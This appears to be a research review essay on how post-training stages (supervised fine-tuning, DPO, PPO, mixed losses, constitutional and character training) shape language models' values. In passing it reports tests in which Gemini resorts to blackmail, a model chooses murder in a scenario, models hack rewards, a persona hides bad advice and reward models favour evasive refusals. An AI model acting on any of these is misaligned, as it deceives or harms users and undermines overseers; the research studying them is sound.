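Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found the same rise and fall. They could also predict which values DPO would strengthen or weaken before running it, by comparing the model's internal activations on the preferred and rejected replies. Their predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.741, where 1 is a perfect ranking. In related predictions in *where do llm values come from*, a random 1% of the data gave similar results to the full dataset, so the signal must be spread thinly throughout it.

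One line of work measures opinions on public questions and the other measures priorities among values, but refusals affect both measurements. A model can demonstrate many of the 265 values, such as respect for intellectual property, simply by declining a request. The rise and fall in Olmo's safety values may largely reflect a change in how often it refuses, just as most of WildChat's neutrality did.

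### A silent reward or weak optimisation

Bhatia and colleagues tested whether the data or the algorithms caused the small drifts by building preference pairs whose two replies differed widely in values. They took 9,453 prompts on their 11 topics from the two preference datasets and had a Qwen model write one reply supporting the topic and one opposing it for each prompt. They always marked the supportive reply as preferred in one version of the data and the opposing reply in the other. The table shows how much the preferred stance's share changed for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

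| Supervised data and topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| WildChat, immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| WildChat, climate | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| WildChat, climate | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |
| Alpaca, immigration | Support | +0.07 | +0.28 | +0.06 |
| Alpaca, immigration | Oppose | +0.37 | +0.26 | −0.02 |
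| Alpaca, climate | Support | +0.09 | +0.19 | +0.07 |
| Alpaca, climate | Oppose | +0.42 | +0.11 | −0.03 |

After WildChat, PPO barely moved the model and DPO moved it a great deal. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's restraint to the KL penalty. When they varied the penalty, a large one held the stances in place and a small one allowed more drift. (For DPO they report less drift at smaller β, the reverse of its usual role.)

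The KL penalty cannot be the whole explanation. Its coefficient was 0.05, so at the optimum a reward gap of 1 would multiply the odds of the preferred stance by e²⁰, or about 485 million. If the reward model had learned the preference even moderately well, the optimal policy would have taken the preferred stance almost every time. Either PPO stopped far short of the optimum, or the reward model failed to distinguish between stances in the policy's own answers.

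The Alpaca results make it less likely that the reward model failed. When the preference data favored opposing replies, PPO raised opposition by 0.42 on climate and 0.37 on immigration, more than DPO did. These increases also contradict the paper's general conclusion that PPO preserves what the model learned in supervised training. The paper's figures for Qwen3-4B after Alpaca cannot be used to resolve this, because their drift magnitudes are identical to Llama's, which looks like a copying error.

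The two starting models may differ because PPO can only reinforce replies that the policy produces. A model that WildChat has taught to avoid taking sides may almost never oppose immigration, which would leave PPO little to reward. But this doesn't explain the result for support on climate. DPO later cut the WildChat model's supportive share on that topic by 0.40, so the model must have been giving supportive answers at least 40% of the time. PPO therefore had many supportive answers to reinforce, but it raised their share by only 0.05.

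The size of the training steps probably matters too. The researchers took their settings from earlier work on each method, so DPO ran with a learning rate of 0.00001, twenty times the rate for PPO and SimPO. SimPO moved the model much less than DPO did, even though it has no reference policy or KL penalty. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to SimPO's margin, because the training signal fades once the preferred reply scores far enough above the rejected one. Yet changing the margin made little difference to the drift, as one would also expect if small steps were the limiting factor. Running all three methods at several learning rates would separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the step size.

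The persistence in these experiments seems to have two causes. With the standard datasets, the reward depended little on stance, and with the synthetic pairs, PPO often optimised too weakly to act on a clear preference. Only the standard datasets test whether the values set by demonstrations persist when the reward depends little on them, and even there the stances on climate moved by as much as 0.27. The DPO results on the synthetic pairs show that a clear preference and larger steps can override those values within a few epochs.

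Olmo 3's RLVR stage is a clearer example of a reward that doesn't bear on values, and *where do llm values come from* found much smaller changes in values there than in the supervised or DPO stages. The values stayed roughly the same even without a KL penalty, presumably because the reward didn't favor any change in them.

### Gemini with and without the later stages

Production models go through far more post-training than these research models, so reinforcement learning might matter more for them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this directly in *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026). The team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised training on Gemini's own data, then compared them with the released models.

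Some tests posed a dilemma in a single prompt and recorded how often the model chose wrongly and how often it seemed aware of being tested. Others measured unsafe answers to harmful requests and needless refusals of harmless ones. In a coding task, the model had to speed up a program timed by a script it could not edit, and a grading model checked for cheating. The team also ran graders over the models' responses to 50,000 anonymised prompts from Google's AI Studio. The supervised-only models' results were very close to those of the released models on all of these tests, which surprised the team.

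Google DeepMind's researchers don't extend the finding to other model families and say that it may change in future versions of Gemini. They also warn that many of the behaviours their graders flagged in the user prompts are probably false alarms. One reader of the post asked how much of the effect comes from pretraining, since the comparison doesn't separate pretraining from supervised training. Another suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might simply be weak. *Value Drifts* has the same ambiguity, since later stages may not change a behaviour either because their rewards don't depend on it or because the training is too weak.

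Even if the result is taken at face value, a reward can also shape a model's values indirectly. Much of the supervised data for a modern model consists of replies from an earlier model, its teacher, which may have gone through reinforcement learning. The teacher's reward then influences the student's values through the demonstrations. This influence would count as an effect of supervised training in the Gemini comparison, which is correct for the student, but the demonstrations could also lack a distinction that the teacher's reward model did not capture.

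### Why deleting bad demonstrations often fails

In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), Google DeepMind's team found that deleting the examples that show a bad value works poorly as a way to remove that value from a model, and looked for the reason. The result is surprising because deletion should work if demonstrations set a model's values.

Gemini showed three traits after supervised training. It expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong. It expressed doubt that the year was 2026 when summarising documents with 2026 dates. It also often resorted to blackmail in a contrived scenario that gave it the chance. Olmo 3 showed none of these traits after its own supervised training, though it may just have failed to detect the opportunity for blackmail.

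The team listed seven possible explanations. A filter might miss mild examples of the trait, or unrelated text from a related model might transmit it. The model might pick up a whole character, either one it knew from pretraining as "Gemini" or one it inferred from the remaining data. The prompts might leave open how the model should behave, or be odd enough to distort its behaviour. Or pretraining might have fixed the trait so firmly that no supervised data could remove it.

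To narrow down the possible causes, the researchers trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's data and varied only which model wrote the replies. With replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model still blackmailed and still doubted the date. With Olmo's original replies, which came from two other models, both traits largely disappeared. Neither pretraining nor the prompts can be the sole cause, since both were the same each time. With two other teachers, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, the student's scores also rose and fell roughly with the teacher's. Distress, by contrast, fell when the researchers switched to Olmo's prompts, and the choice of teacher made little difference.

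The team then swapped the replies on selected prompts. About 7% of the 10,000 prompts had a date in one of the replies, and about 5% involved role-play. The student doubted the date when it was trained on Gemini's replies to the date prompts and Olmo's replies to the rest, but not when the two sources were reversed. Swapping the replies to the role-play prompts had the same effect on blackmail. The researchers interpret this as a sign that Gemini tends to play along with a scenario, even when it involves blackmail. But deleting those prompts instead of replacing the replies changed almost nothing.

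The difference makes sense because a model trained by imitation has no demonstration for a kind of prompt once the example is deleted, while a replacement shows it what to do instead. After a deletion, its behaviour on those prompts depends on what it generalises from the rest of the data, which in this case still came from Gemini. For a developer worried about steering, this suggests writing good two-sided replies to questions like the woman's, perhaps with the reasons for them, rather than only removing the replies that steer.

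Filtering by content can fail if the remaining examples carry a value without expressing it. Earlier work on "subliminal learning" showed that a model can pass on a trait through unrelated text, such as lists of numbers, mostly when teacher and student share the same starting weights. Google DeepMind's team considered this explanation less likely for Gemini because 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash start from different weights. More recent evidence weakens that argument. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of a Qwen model, one more willing to risk harming people for a business goal and one less willing. They had both versions answer the same science and technical questions and kept only the questions that both answered correctly. They then trained three smaller models, two of them from other developers, on the answers.

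The students scored higher on knowledge questions and also took on their teacher's attitude to harm. In business scenarios with a stated risk to people, a Granite model avoided the harmful option 28% of the time after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and 52% of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding one. Nothing in the training data mentioned this choice. Part of the signal was in the roughly 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have chosen different next words, often ordinary ones such as "how" or "rather". Leaving those tokens out of the loss narrowed the gap between the Granite students by more than half, but most of the gap remained for a Qwen student. Having another model paraphrase the answers did not remove the gap either.

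The experiment shows that a developer can check every demonstration for accuracy and offensive content and still transmit a value. Teachers built from a Mistral model transmitted their attitudes more weakly, though, and hardly at all to Granite. The researchers had also given the teachers these attitudes on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly values pass between ordinary models.

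Tang and Yen then tried to correct the students that had learned from the harm-accepting teacher. Supervised training on safety data reduced their harm avoidance to below 5%, and they complied with more harmful requests. DPO on general safety comparisons raised harm avoidance from 31% to 39% in the Qwen student and from 28% to 66% in the Granite student. Students of the unmodified teacher also improved with DPO and still scored higher, at 52% for Qwen and 73% for Granite. DPO narrowed the gap between the Granite students from 17 percentage points to 7, but the gap between the Qwen students only from 15 to 13.

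## Mixing pretraining or demonstration losses into preference training

Developers usually train a model on demonstrations first and on comparisons in a later stage, so preference training can undo what the model learned from the demonstrations. A developer can instead continue imitation training during preference training by adding a next-word loss on pretraining text or demonstrations to every update. OpenAI did this with pretraining text for InstructGPT, and other researchers later added a supervised loss to DPO. Both additions were originally meant to limit the damage from preference training rather than to teach values.

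### The InstructGPT objective

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT to maximise

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ].

The first average is over customers' prompts x and the policy's own replies y, and it contains the reward model's score and the KL penalty. The second is over passages z from GPT-3's pretraining data. Maximising log π(z), the log-probability of a whole passage, is ordinary pretraining, and γ sets the weight of this term. The method is plain PPO when γ is zero and PPO-ptx otherwise.

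Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. They shifted their reward model's scores without rescaling them, so a gap between two scores is still the log-odds of a labeller's choice, and the break-even formula for the KL optimum applies directly. If the starting model's odds are 4:1 in favour of the two-sided reply, a reward gap of 0.02 × ln 4 ≈ 0.028 cancels them, which is the gap produced when labellers favour steering by 50.7% to 49.3%. The KL penalty alone therefore gave very little protection to a habit that the reward model scored slightly too low.

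For each batch, the policy writes replies to 512 prompts and the reward model scores them. The training code then subtracts a KL penalty from each score, which is 0.046 points for a reply that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start. The code splits the batch into eight groups of 64 replies. For each group, it computes the PPO gradient and the gradient of the log-probability of 512 pretraining passages. It multiplies the pretraining gradient by γ = 27.8, adds the PPO gradient and changes the weights once. The full run of 256,000 replies takes 4,000 of these steps and uses about two million pretraining passages. Because the two gradients differ in size before the multiplication, a γ of 27.8 doesn't mean that pretraining counts 28 times as much as the reward.

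Using eight passages per reply was a compromise. With four, the model often got worse at predicting pretraining text as training went on. With 32, early experiments gave somewhat better human ratings, but training took several times as long. Even using eight doubled the training time.

### Effects on benchmarks and on values

Ouyang and colleagues used the mixing to remedy what they call an alignment tax, meaning that after PPO the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public language benchmarks. The table shows results for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters. The prompts for the reading and translation tests included worked examples.

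| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2, F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP, F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| True answers (TruthfulQA, question-and-answer prompt) | 28% | 76% | 71% |
| Toxicity, no instruction (lower is better) | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Gender bias (Winogender, entropy) | 0.735 | 0.618 | 0.737 |
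| Stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs, entropy) | 0.410 | 0.326 | 0.413 |

Mixing recovered most of the lost performance on these reading and translation tests. It helped less when the prompt had no worked examples. In that setting, DROP fell from 27.5 to 13.1 under PPO and recovered only to 15.2 with mixing. Labellers liked the models trained with and without mixing about equally, and their ratings hardly depended on the exact value of γ.

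Strengthening the KL penalty did not work as well as mixing in pretraining data. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a pretraining coefficient (γ) of 20 or more reversed the performance drops on SQuADv2 and DROP. Raising the KL coefficient (β) as far as 2.0, a hundred times the default, never fully reversed them and sharply reduced the reward. One likely reason is that the KL penalty covers only the policy's replies to customers' prompts, so the model can get worse at other kinds of text without being directly penalized, whereas the pretraining term covers that text.

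The developers of Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, used the same technique in 2023 but viewed the KL penalty more favourably. They found that, with their reward model, the penalty was enough to protect common sense and reading comprehension, though they did not claim this for code and mathematics. They also found that too large a pretraining coefficient considerably impeded alignment to the reward model, while one that was too small barely reduced the alignment tax.

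The other rows of the table are more relevant to values. Mixing lowered the share of answers automatically scored as true on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, for all three model sizes and all three ways of prompting. With the prompt used in the table, the smallest model's share fell from 55% to 30%, just below GPT-3's 31%. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic scoring overstated PPO's gains, so part of this drop may be due to the scoring. But human raters also judged the smallest PPO-ptx model slightly less truthful than GPT-3, and the other PPO models more truthful than GPT-3.

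On the bias tests, mixing appears to help, but only by returning scores to about GPT-3's level after PPO had lowered them. Each test compares the probabilities of two sentences that differ in, for example, a pronoun. An entropy of 1 means the model has no preference between them, so higher scores count as less biased. For all three model sizes and both tests, PPO-ptx ended within about 0.01 of GPT-3. Mixing also returned toxicity without an instruction to GPT-3's level, which was slightly worse than PPO's.

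The bias tests use bare sentences, much like the text used for the extra loss term. When the prompt asked for a respectful answer, PPO-ptx no longer matched GPT-3. The largest PPO-ptx model scored 0.243 on CrowS-Pairs, compared with 0.270 for plain PPO and 0.362 for GPT-3. The mixing seems to have restored the pretrained model's behaviour, good or bad, mainly on text that resembled pretraining data. Ouyang and colleagues warn that mixing could bring back undesirable behaviour from that data, and suggest filtering out toxic text.

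### Why general text is a weak source of values

If the policy had separate parameters for every prompt, the objective would split into independent parts, and the pretraining term would not contain the parameters for the question about the father with dementia. The best policy for that question would then be the same as without mixing, whatever the value of γ. A reward gap that turned 4:1 odds into 1:1 without mixing would still do so with it.

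Real models share parameters, so training on web text can affect the reply. After a small step of size s, the pretraining term changes the log-odds of reply y₁ over reply y₂ by approximately

s · γ · g · ( ∇log π(y₁ | x) − ∇log π(y₂ | x) ),

where g is the gradient of the passages' average log-probability. With separate parameters this product is zero. With shared ones, its sign depends on whether the changes that make web passages likelier also favour the two-sided reply. The web contains patient advice columns and a great deal of sales copy, and nobody chose the balance between them to express a value.

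The pretraining term is also limited because the model already fits this kind of text well at the end of pretraining, so the average gradient g is close to zero there. As preference training moves the model away, g grows and points roughly back towards the pretrained model. The KL penalty instead usually pulls towards the reference policy, which has already learned from demonstrations. If the 4:1 habit came from demonstrations and the base model had no preference between the replies, the pretraining term would tend to weaken the habit wherever it had an effect.

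The pull back toward the base model can still be useful when rewards on other topics make the model pushier about family decisions, because a loss on varied text might limit the general shift toward pushiness. This would preserve a good tendency the base model already had, but it could not add a new one.

Text selected for its values would have a different effect. If every passage described advisers who set out the options and left the decision to the person asking, and explained why, the model would not fit this text perfectly at the start. During preference training, the gradient would therefore keep pushing the model towards predicting such text. The developer could choose which values this push favoured, though the effect would still have to carry over from documents to replies.

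No published experiment seems to have mixed such text into reinforcement learning updates, though several have run related tests. *Alignment Pretraining* compared kinds of value-laden text during midtraining. Adding 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include well-behaved AI systems gave poor results. Synthetic documents about specific high-stakes behaviours worked much better, perhaps because those documents described situations like the ones in the tests. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on an equal mix of ordinary pretraining text and synthetic documents. The documents presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with being aligned, but they did not protect the model from the wider misalignment that learning to hack rewards can cause.

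The timing of the mixing may matter too. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) combined about 10,000 examples of a target behaviour, written by other models, with about 3,000 of Qwen3-32B's own replies to unrelated prompts. When the researchers shuffled the two together from the start, the model kept its science knowledge and chose murder in about 5% of runs of a test scenario. In an earlier series of models that received the unrelated replies only after the behaviour training, science knowledge also recovered, but the murder rate was 48%. These results suggest that a developer should keep the value data in the mix throughout, although the two runs did not start from exactly the same checkpoint. Both used only supervised training, so they don't show how well this would work against a reward.

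### From pretraining text to demonstrations

If the extra loss is computed on demonstrations, a value doesn't have to transfer from web text to chat. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) kept the InstructGPT-style term but computed it on the supervised fine-tuning data, because its base model's pretraining data was unavailable. If the fine-tuning data includes questions like the woman's, the term acts directly on the policy's replies to them.

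A small calculation shows how much this can change. With 4:1 reference odds, β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 0.5 in favour of steering, the two-sided reply keeps a share of only 2.6% at the KL optimum. Now add γ times the average log-probability of demonstrations that are 80% two-sided, and let p be the share of two-sided replies. The best p satisfies

−0.5 − 0.1 ( log( p / (1 − p) ) − log 4 ) + γ ( 0.8/p − 0.2/(1 − p) ) = 0.

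With γ = 0.1 the share is 27%, and with γ = 1 it is 71%. The term 0.8/p grows without limit as p approaches zero, so the loss acts most strongly to preserve a demonstrated habit when that habit is about to disappear. It acts just as strongly when the reward model is right and the demonstrations are wrong, a trade-off Qwen's developers encountered when they used large coefficients.

### A supervised loss as a guard against reward errors

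Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give a theoretical reason for adding a supervised loss to preference training. A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons, so it can badly overrate replies unlike any in the data, and the policy may then learn to produce them. Their remedy is to choose the policy that does best against the least favourable reward model that still fits the comparisons reasonably well:

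max over π, min over r of { η E[ r(x, y) − r(x, y′) − β KL( π ‖ π₀ ) ] + L(r) }.

Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a baseline such as the preferred replies in the dataset, and L(r) is the Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons. We can imagine an opponent who chooses r to make the policy score worse than the baseline while keeping L(r) low. Contradicting the comparisons raises L(r), but giving a low score to a reply that appears in no comparison does not, so a policy that relies on such replies does badly. The weight η sets how much lowering the policy's relative score matters to the opponent compared with fitting the comparisons.

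This looks hard to train, but it simplifies. For well-behaved classes of reward model, the maximum and minimum can change places. The best policy for a given r is then the KL optimum, which satisfies r = β log( π / π₀ ) + β log Z. When Liu and colleagues substitute this, the log Z terms cancel and the problem becomes minimising

L_DPO(π) − ηβ E[ log π(y′ | x) ].

The last term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the baseline replies. Liu and colleagues call the method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). They prove that the resulting policy's shortfall against any policy the data covers well shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons.

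They illustrate it with three replies, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the dataset contains a single comparison, in which a beat b. Because a and b start out equally likely, the DPO loss is

log( 1 + ( π(b) / π(a) )^β ).

The DPO loss starts at log 2 and reaches its minimum of zero whenever π(b) is zero and π(a) is positive. A policy that gives replies a, b and c probabilities of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 therefore has the same DPO loss as one that gives them 1, 0 and 0, even though half of the first policy's replies would be c, the worst one. RPO adds −log π(a), multiplied by a weight, to the loss. Since −log π(a) is 0.69 for the first policy and 0 for the second, the second has the lower RPO loss for any positive weight.

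In the dementia example, a might be a two-sided reply, b a curt refusal and c a steering reply that no labeller saw. The supervised loss would then keep probability on the two-sided reply, which helps when a reward model misses a distinction because the data has no case like it.

The supervised loss does not help if labellers saw steering replies and failed to notice the steering. Liu and colleagues' proof assumes that the comparisons reflect the true reward, apart from random noise. The loss also copies whatever values the preferred replies express. In datasets with the low value gap that Bhatia and colleagues found, it would mostly reinforce the stance of whoever wrote the replies, often another language model. The method allows other baselines, so a developer could use separately written two-sided demonstrations, but the guarantee only holds if the comparison data covers them.

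### The direction of the gradient

DPO already has a parameter, β, that is supposed to keep the policy near its starting point. Liu and colleagues explain why it can't do the supervised loss's job. For one pair, a DPO step moves the weights along

w ( ∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x) ),

where the positive number w depends on β and on how well the policy already separates the replies. Changing β changes w and so the length of the step. The direction stays the same, with equal weight on raising the preferred reply and lowering the rejected one. The supervised loss adds ηβ ∇log π(y⁺ | x) when the baseline consists of preferred replies. If w and ηβ are both 0.05, the preferred reply's gradient gets a weight of 0.10 and the rejected one's gets −0.05, which is a different direction.

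In a batch of many pairs, however, β changes the pairs' relative weights, so it can change the direction of the total step. The argument also applies only to DPO, because in PPO the KL penalty adds its own gradient, and changing its weight changes the direction.

The extra push matters because DPO only needs the gap between the two replies to grow, which can happen even as both become less likely, as long as the rejected reply falls faster. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared the log-probabilities of test replies before and after DPO and found that, on average, they fell for both preferred and rejected replies. The lost probability has to go to other replies, which may be better or worse than either. In experiments on two 7-billion-parameter Zephyr recipes, Liu and colleagues found that RPO greatly reduced the decline for preferred replies and outperformed DPO on two standard chat benchmarks.

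### Mixed losses in recent work

More recent experiments suggest that the supervised loss works best at a small weight and protects a narrow range of behaviour. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried weights from 0.01 to 0.5 for a supervised loss on the preferred replies. At 0.5, that loss was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. A weight of 0.03 gave the best score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general chat quality. A developer who tunes the weight for chat quality may therefore choose one too small to preserve a value when training strongly rewards something else.

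Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 549 comparisons about company filings, using the RPO loss at a weight of 0.5. In eight runs, the preferred replies stayed about as likely as before, and over 96% of the growing gap between preferred and rejected replies came from the rejected ones becoming less likely. The model's accuracy at extracting details from filings barely changed, but its accuracy at sorting queries into five categories, a task absent from the comparisons, fell from 94% to 64%. No run omitted RPO's supervised loss, so Yuan can't say whether that loss reduced or worsened the fall. The result shows that a model can get worse at a task outside the comparisons even when its preferred replies stay about as likely. A value that the preferred replies don't express could weaken in the same way, though Yuan did not test values or safety.

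Other work merges imitation and reinforcement learning more fully. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, use a form of reinforcement learning in which each update raises the likelihood of the policy's own correct answers. Pretraining text, demonstrations and correct answers can then share one loss, and the developer only has to choose their proportions. On reasoning puzzles, a 124-million-parameter model trained this way was more accurate than one trained in stages with the same amount of compute. There are still trade-offs, because the proportions and timing of the mix affect accuracy, coverage (the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts) and how well the model keeps earlier abilities. Qwen's developers faced a similar choice when they set their pretraining coefficient.

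The original reason for mixing may also have weakened. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, mainly because the model trains on its own outputs rather than because of the KL penalty. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), a combined reinforcement learning and supervised objective preserved abilities outside mathematics just as well as reinforcement learning alone, whereas recipes based on supervised training lost 5 to 8 percentage points. If reinforcement learning forgets little, a developer has less reason to add an extra loss, which doubled the training time in InstructGPT's case. But these experiments measured abilities, and a model can keep its abilities while its values change.

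It is unclear how many current pipelines still use such losses. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that developers usually apply the two methods one after the other, and Olmo 3's published recipe does the same. But one of those stages can still include a small retention loss, so neither source shows that the leading developers have abandoned the practice.

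## Constitution and character data in conversation form

A model trained with a supervised loss learns whatever the demonstrations contain, so the developer has to choose their content. In character training, a language model usually writes the replies with the constitution in its prompt, and the developer removes the constitution before training. With this approach, called context distillation, the trained model should act as if the constitution were in its prompt.

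### Critique and revision

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful replies. They wrote 16 short principles and had a model apply them to its own answers.

The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would answer almost anything. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers then prompted the model to list the ways its reply was harmful or illegal, and it answered that hacking someone's wifi is an invasion of privacy. Finally, they asked it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, and it advised the user against hacking and warned of legal trouble. The training example keeps the user's question and the rewritten reply and drops everything in between.

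A revised reply can go through the same steps again with another principle drawn at random. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds on 182,831 prompts, most of them machine-written and all meant to provoke bad behaviour. This produced about 731,000 revisions. They added about 271,000 ordinary helpful replies to keep the model useful, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the mixture.

Crowdworkers judged the result more harmless than the helpful-only model but less harmless than a model trained by reinforcement learning on human judgements of harm. Bai and colleagues used it mainly as the starting point for reinforcement learning with a reward model that learned harmlessness from AI comparisons. Large models revised their replies about as well without the critiques. Many critiques were inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still usually better than the original replies.

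The method also addressed a fault in Anthropic's earlier reward model. The crowdworkers who produced its training data had chosen the more harmless of two replies, so they often picked a canned "I can't answer that". Bai and colleagues think the reward model learned to favour evasion as a result. The revised replies were rarely evasive, because the model usually engaged with the question and explained its objection. Training on them could therefore teach a model to value explaining an objection over evading the question, whereas the older reward model probably scored evasion higher.

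### Anthropic's 2026 constitution

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long constitution that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants. Claude uses the constitution to generate several kinds of training data: material that teaches its contents, conversations where it might apply, replies in line with its values, and rankings of possible replies.

In the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), Amanda Askell, the constitution's main author, explains that a model can generate a relevant conversation, read the full constitution (about 20,000 words) and reason about what response it would recommend. That response becomes supervised training data. In reinforcement learning, a model given the same document compares several replies and picks the one that fits it best, and that choice becomes the reward. Because the constitution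 also shaped the reward, a good trait in a released Claude model is weak evidence about the effect of conversation data.

The argument for including reasons concerns generalisation. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith give the example of a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. If Claude had to follow the rule even when it didn't serve the user, it might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. That lesson could affect its replies on unrelated subjects. They present this as Anthropic's current understanding, and the constitution itself contains no experiments to support it.

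### Eleven personas

Anthropic has not published its full recipe, but *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) provides a complete one with code, data and trained models. It includes constitutions for 11 personas. Most of the personas are styles, such as sarcastic, poetic or nonchalant, but three bear more directly on values: a loving assistant, one devoted to human flourishing, and a malicious one that hides bad advice in helpful-sounding replies. Each constitution has about ten first-person statements. The humorous persona's, for example, includes one about finding thoughtful ways to bring levity to serious topics.

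In the next step, distillation, a larger teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation). The student answers the same prompts without the constitution. DPO then trains the student, treating the teacher's reply as preferred and the student's own as rejected. The recipe also includes a KL penalty and, at a weight of 0.1, a supervised loss on the preferred replies. Other researchers use similar mixed losses against reward errors.

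Building pairs this way should avoid the small value gap that Bhatia and colleagues found in standard preference data, because only one reply in each pair comes from a model given the constitution. But the two replies also come from different models, so the student may learn some of GLM's general tendencies along with the persona.

In the last stage, the distilled model responds 1,000 times to each of ten prompts that ask it to reflect on itself, such as a request for a long Wikipedia-style biography. It also generates 2,000 ten-turn conversations in which it plays both sides. Maiya and colleagues fine-tune the model on all 12,000 transcripts. They hope the model will fill in character details that the constitution leaves out. A nonchalant Llama model, for instance, wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

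Maiya and colleagues applied the recipe to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B and tested whether the personas went deeper than role-play. They trained a classifier to identify the persona behind a reply, then told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. Models given the persona only in a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. On average, the fine-tuned models stayed in character more reliably than prompted models or models changed by activation steering, which adds a vector for a trait to a model's internal activations.

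In another test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation, the user said "Tell me more", and the fine-tuned model wrote the second reply. The first two rows of the table give the classifier's F1 score on that second reply, where 1 means the classifier identified every persona correctly. The other rows show how often an AI judge found the fully trained model's replies more coherent than the alternative's.

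| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| F1, distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than prompting | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| More coherent than steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |
| More coherent than distillation only | 77% | 75% | 88% |

The introspective text made a clear difference, but GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the judge of coherence, and may favour replies that resemble its own. The paper reports almost no loss of general ability except with the malicious persona, whose constitution calls for misleading answers. Another exception is Qwen's TruthfulQA score, which dropped about seven points with both the loving and flourishing personas.

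These tests mostly measure manner. When a user asks where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, poetic and caring versions of Llama all decline, but in different tones. A classifier that can tell them apart shows that each has kept its style, but a warm and gentle model could still steer the woman with the ailing father towards moving home. A test of preferences comes somewhat closer to measuring values. The researchers gave each model two traits from a list of about 150, told it to adopt one without revealing which, and had a judge infer its choice. After training with the loving constitution, the three models ranked the traits much more similarly, with the average correlation rising from 0.44 to 0.87. They also moved away from traits opposed to the constitution, such as arrogance, even though it did not list them as things to avoid.

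Maiya and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned releases of all three models, which the developers had already post-trained. Character training came last, and no reinforcement learning followed it. The hostile prompts therefore test whether a user can talk the model out of its character, but not whether the character would survive thousands of further weight updates.

### A preference with a number attached

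A constitution can also describe a preference exact enough to score. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to make models cautious with money and other resources, because a risk-averse AI with bad goals might accept a modest payment for cooperating instead of gambling on a rebellion. Their constitutions specify the utility function

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x),

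with x in dollars. An agent with this function values a coin flip for $100 at about $38, so it prefers a certain $40 to the flip but would refuse a certain $5. This makes it possible to detect too much caution as well as too little.

The student writes replies to open-ended questions about decisions under uncertainty, while a frozen copy of the same model with the constitution c in its prompt acts as teacher. Training minimises

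KL( π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | c, x) ).

This is the KL penalty from reinforcement learning, except that the reference policy has the constitution in its prompt. At the exact optimum, the student would answer without the constitution just as the teacher does with it.

None of the training questions used the test's format, a menu of options with stated probabilities. Both Gemma models nearly matched their prompted teachers on that test, while both Qwen models improved much less. When Dhoot and colleagues changed the format, for example by replacing the numbers with words like "likely" or requiring the model to act through a tool, the order reversed. The best Qwen students chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on worked examples in the original format. With Gemma, the models trained on examples did as well or better.

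The 90% and 95% figures come from the best of 12 constitutions, a selection that favours character training. Still, when the example-trained models had no menu to choose from, they often fell back on their training template and put the whole budget on the gamble. They had partly learned how to answer menus, which a description of the character seems less likely to teach.

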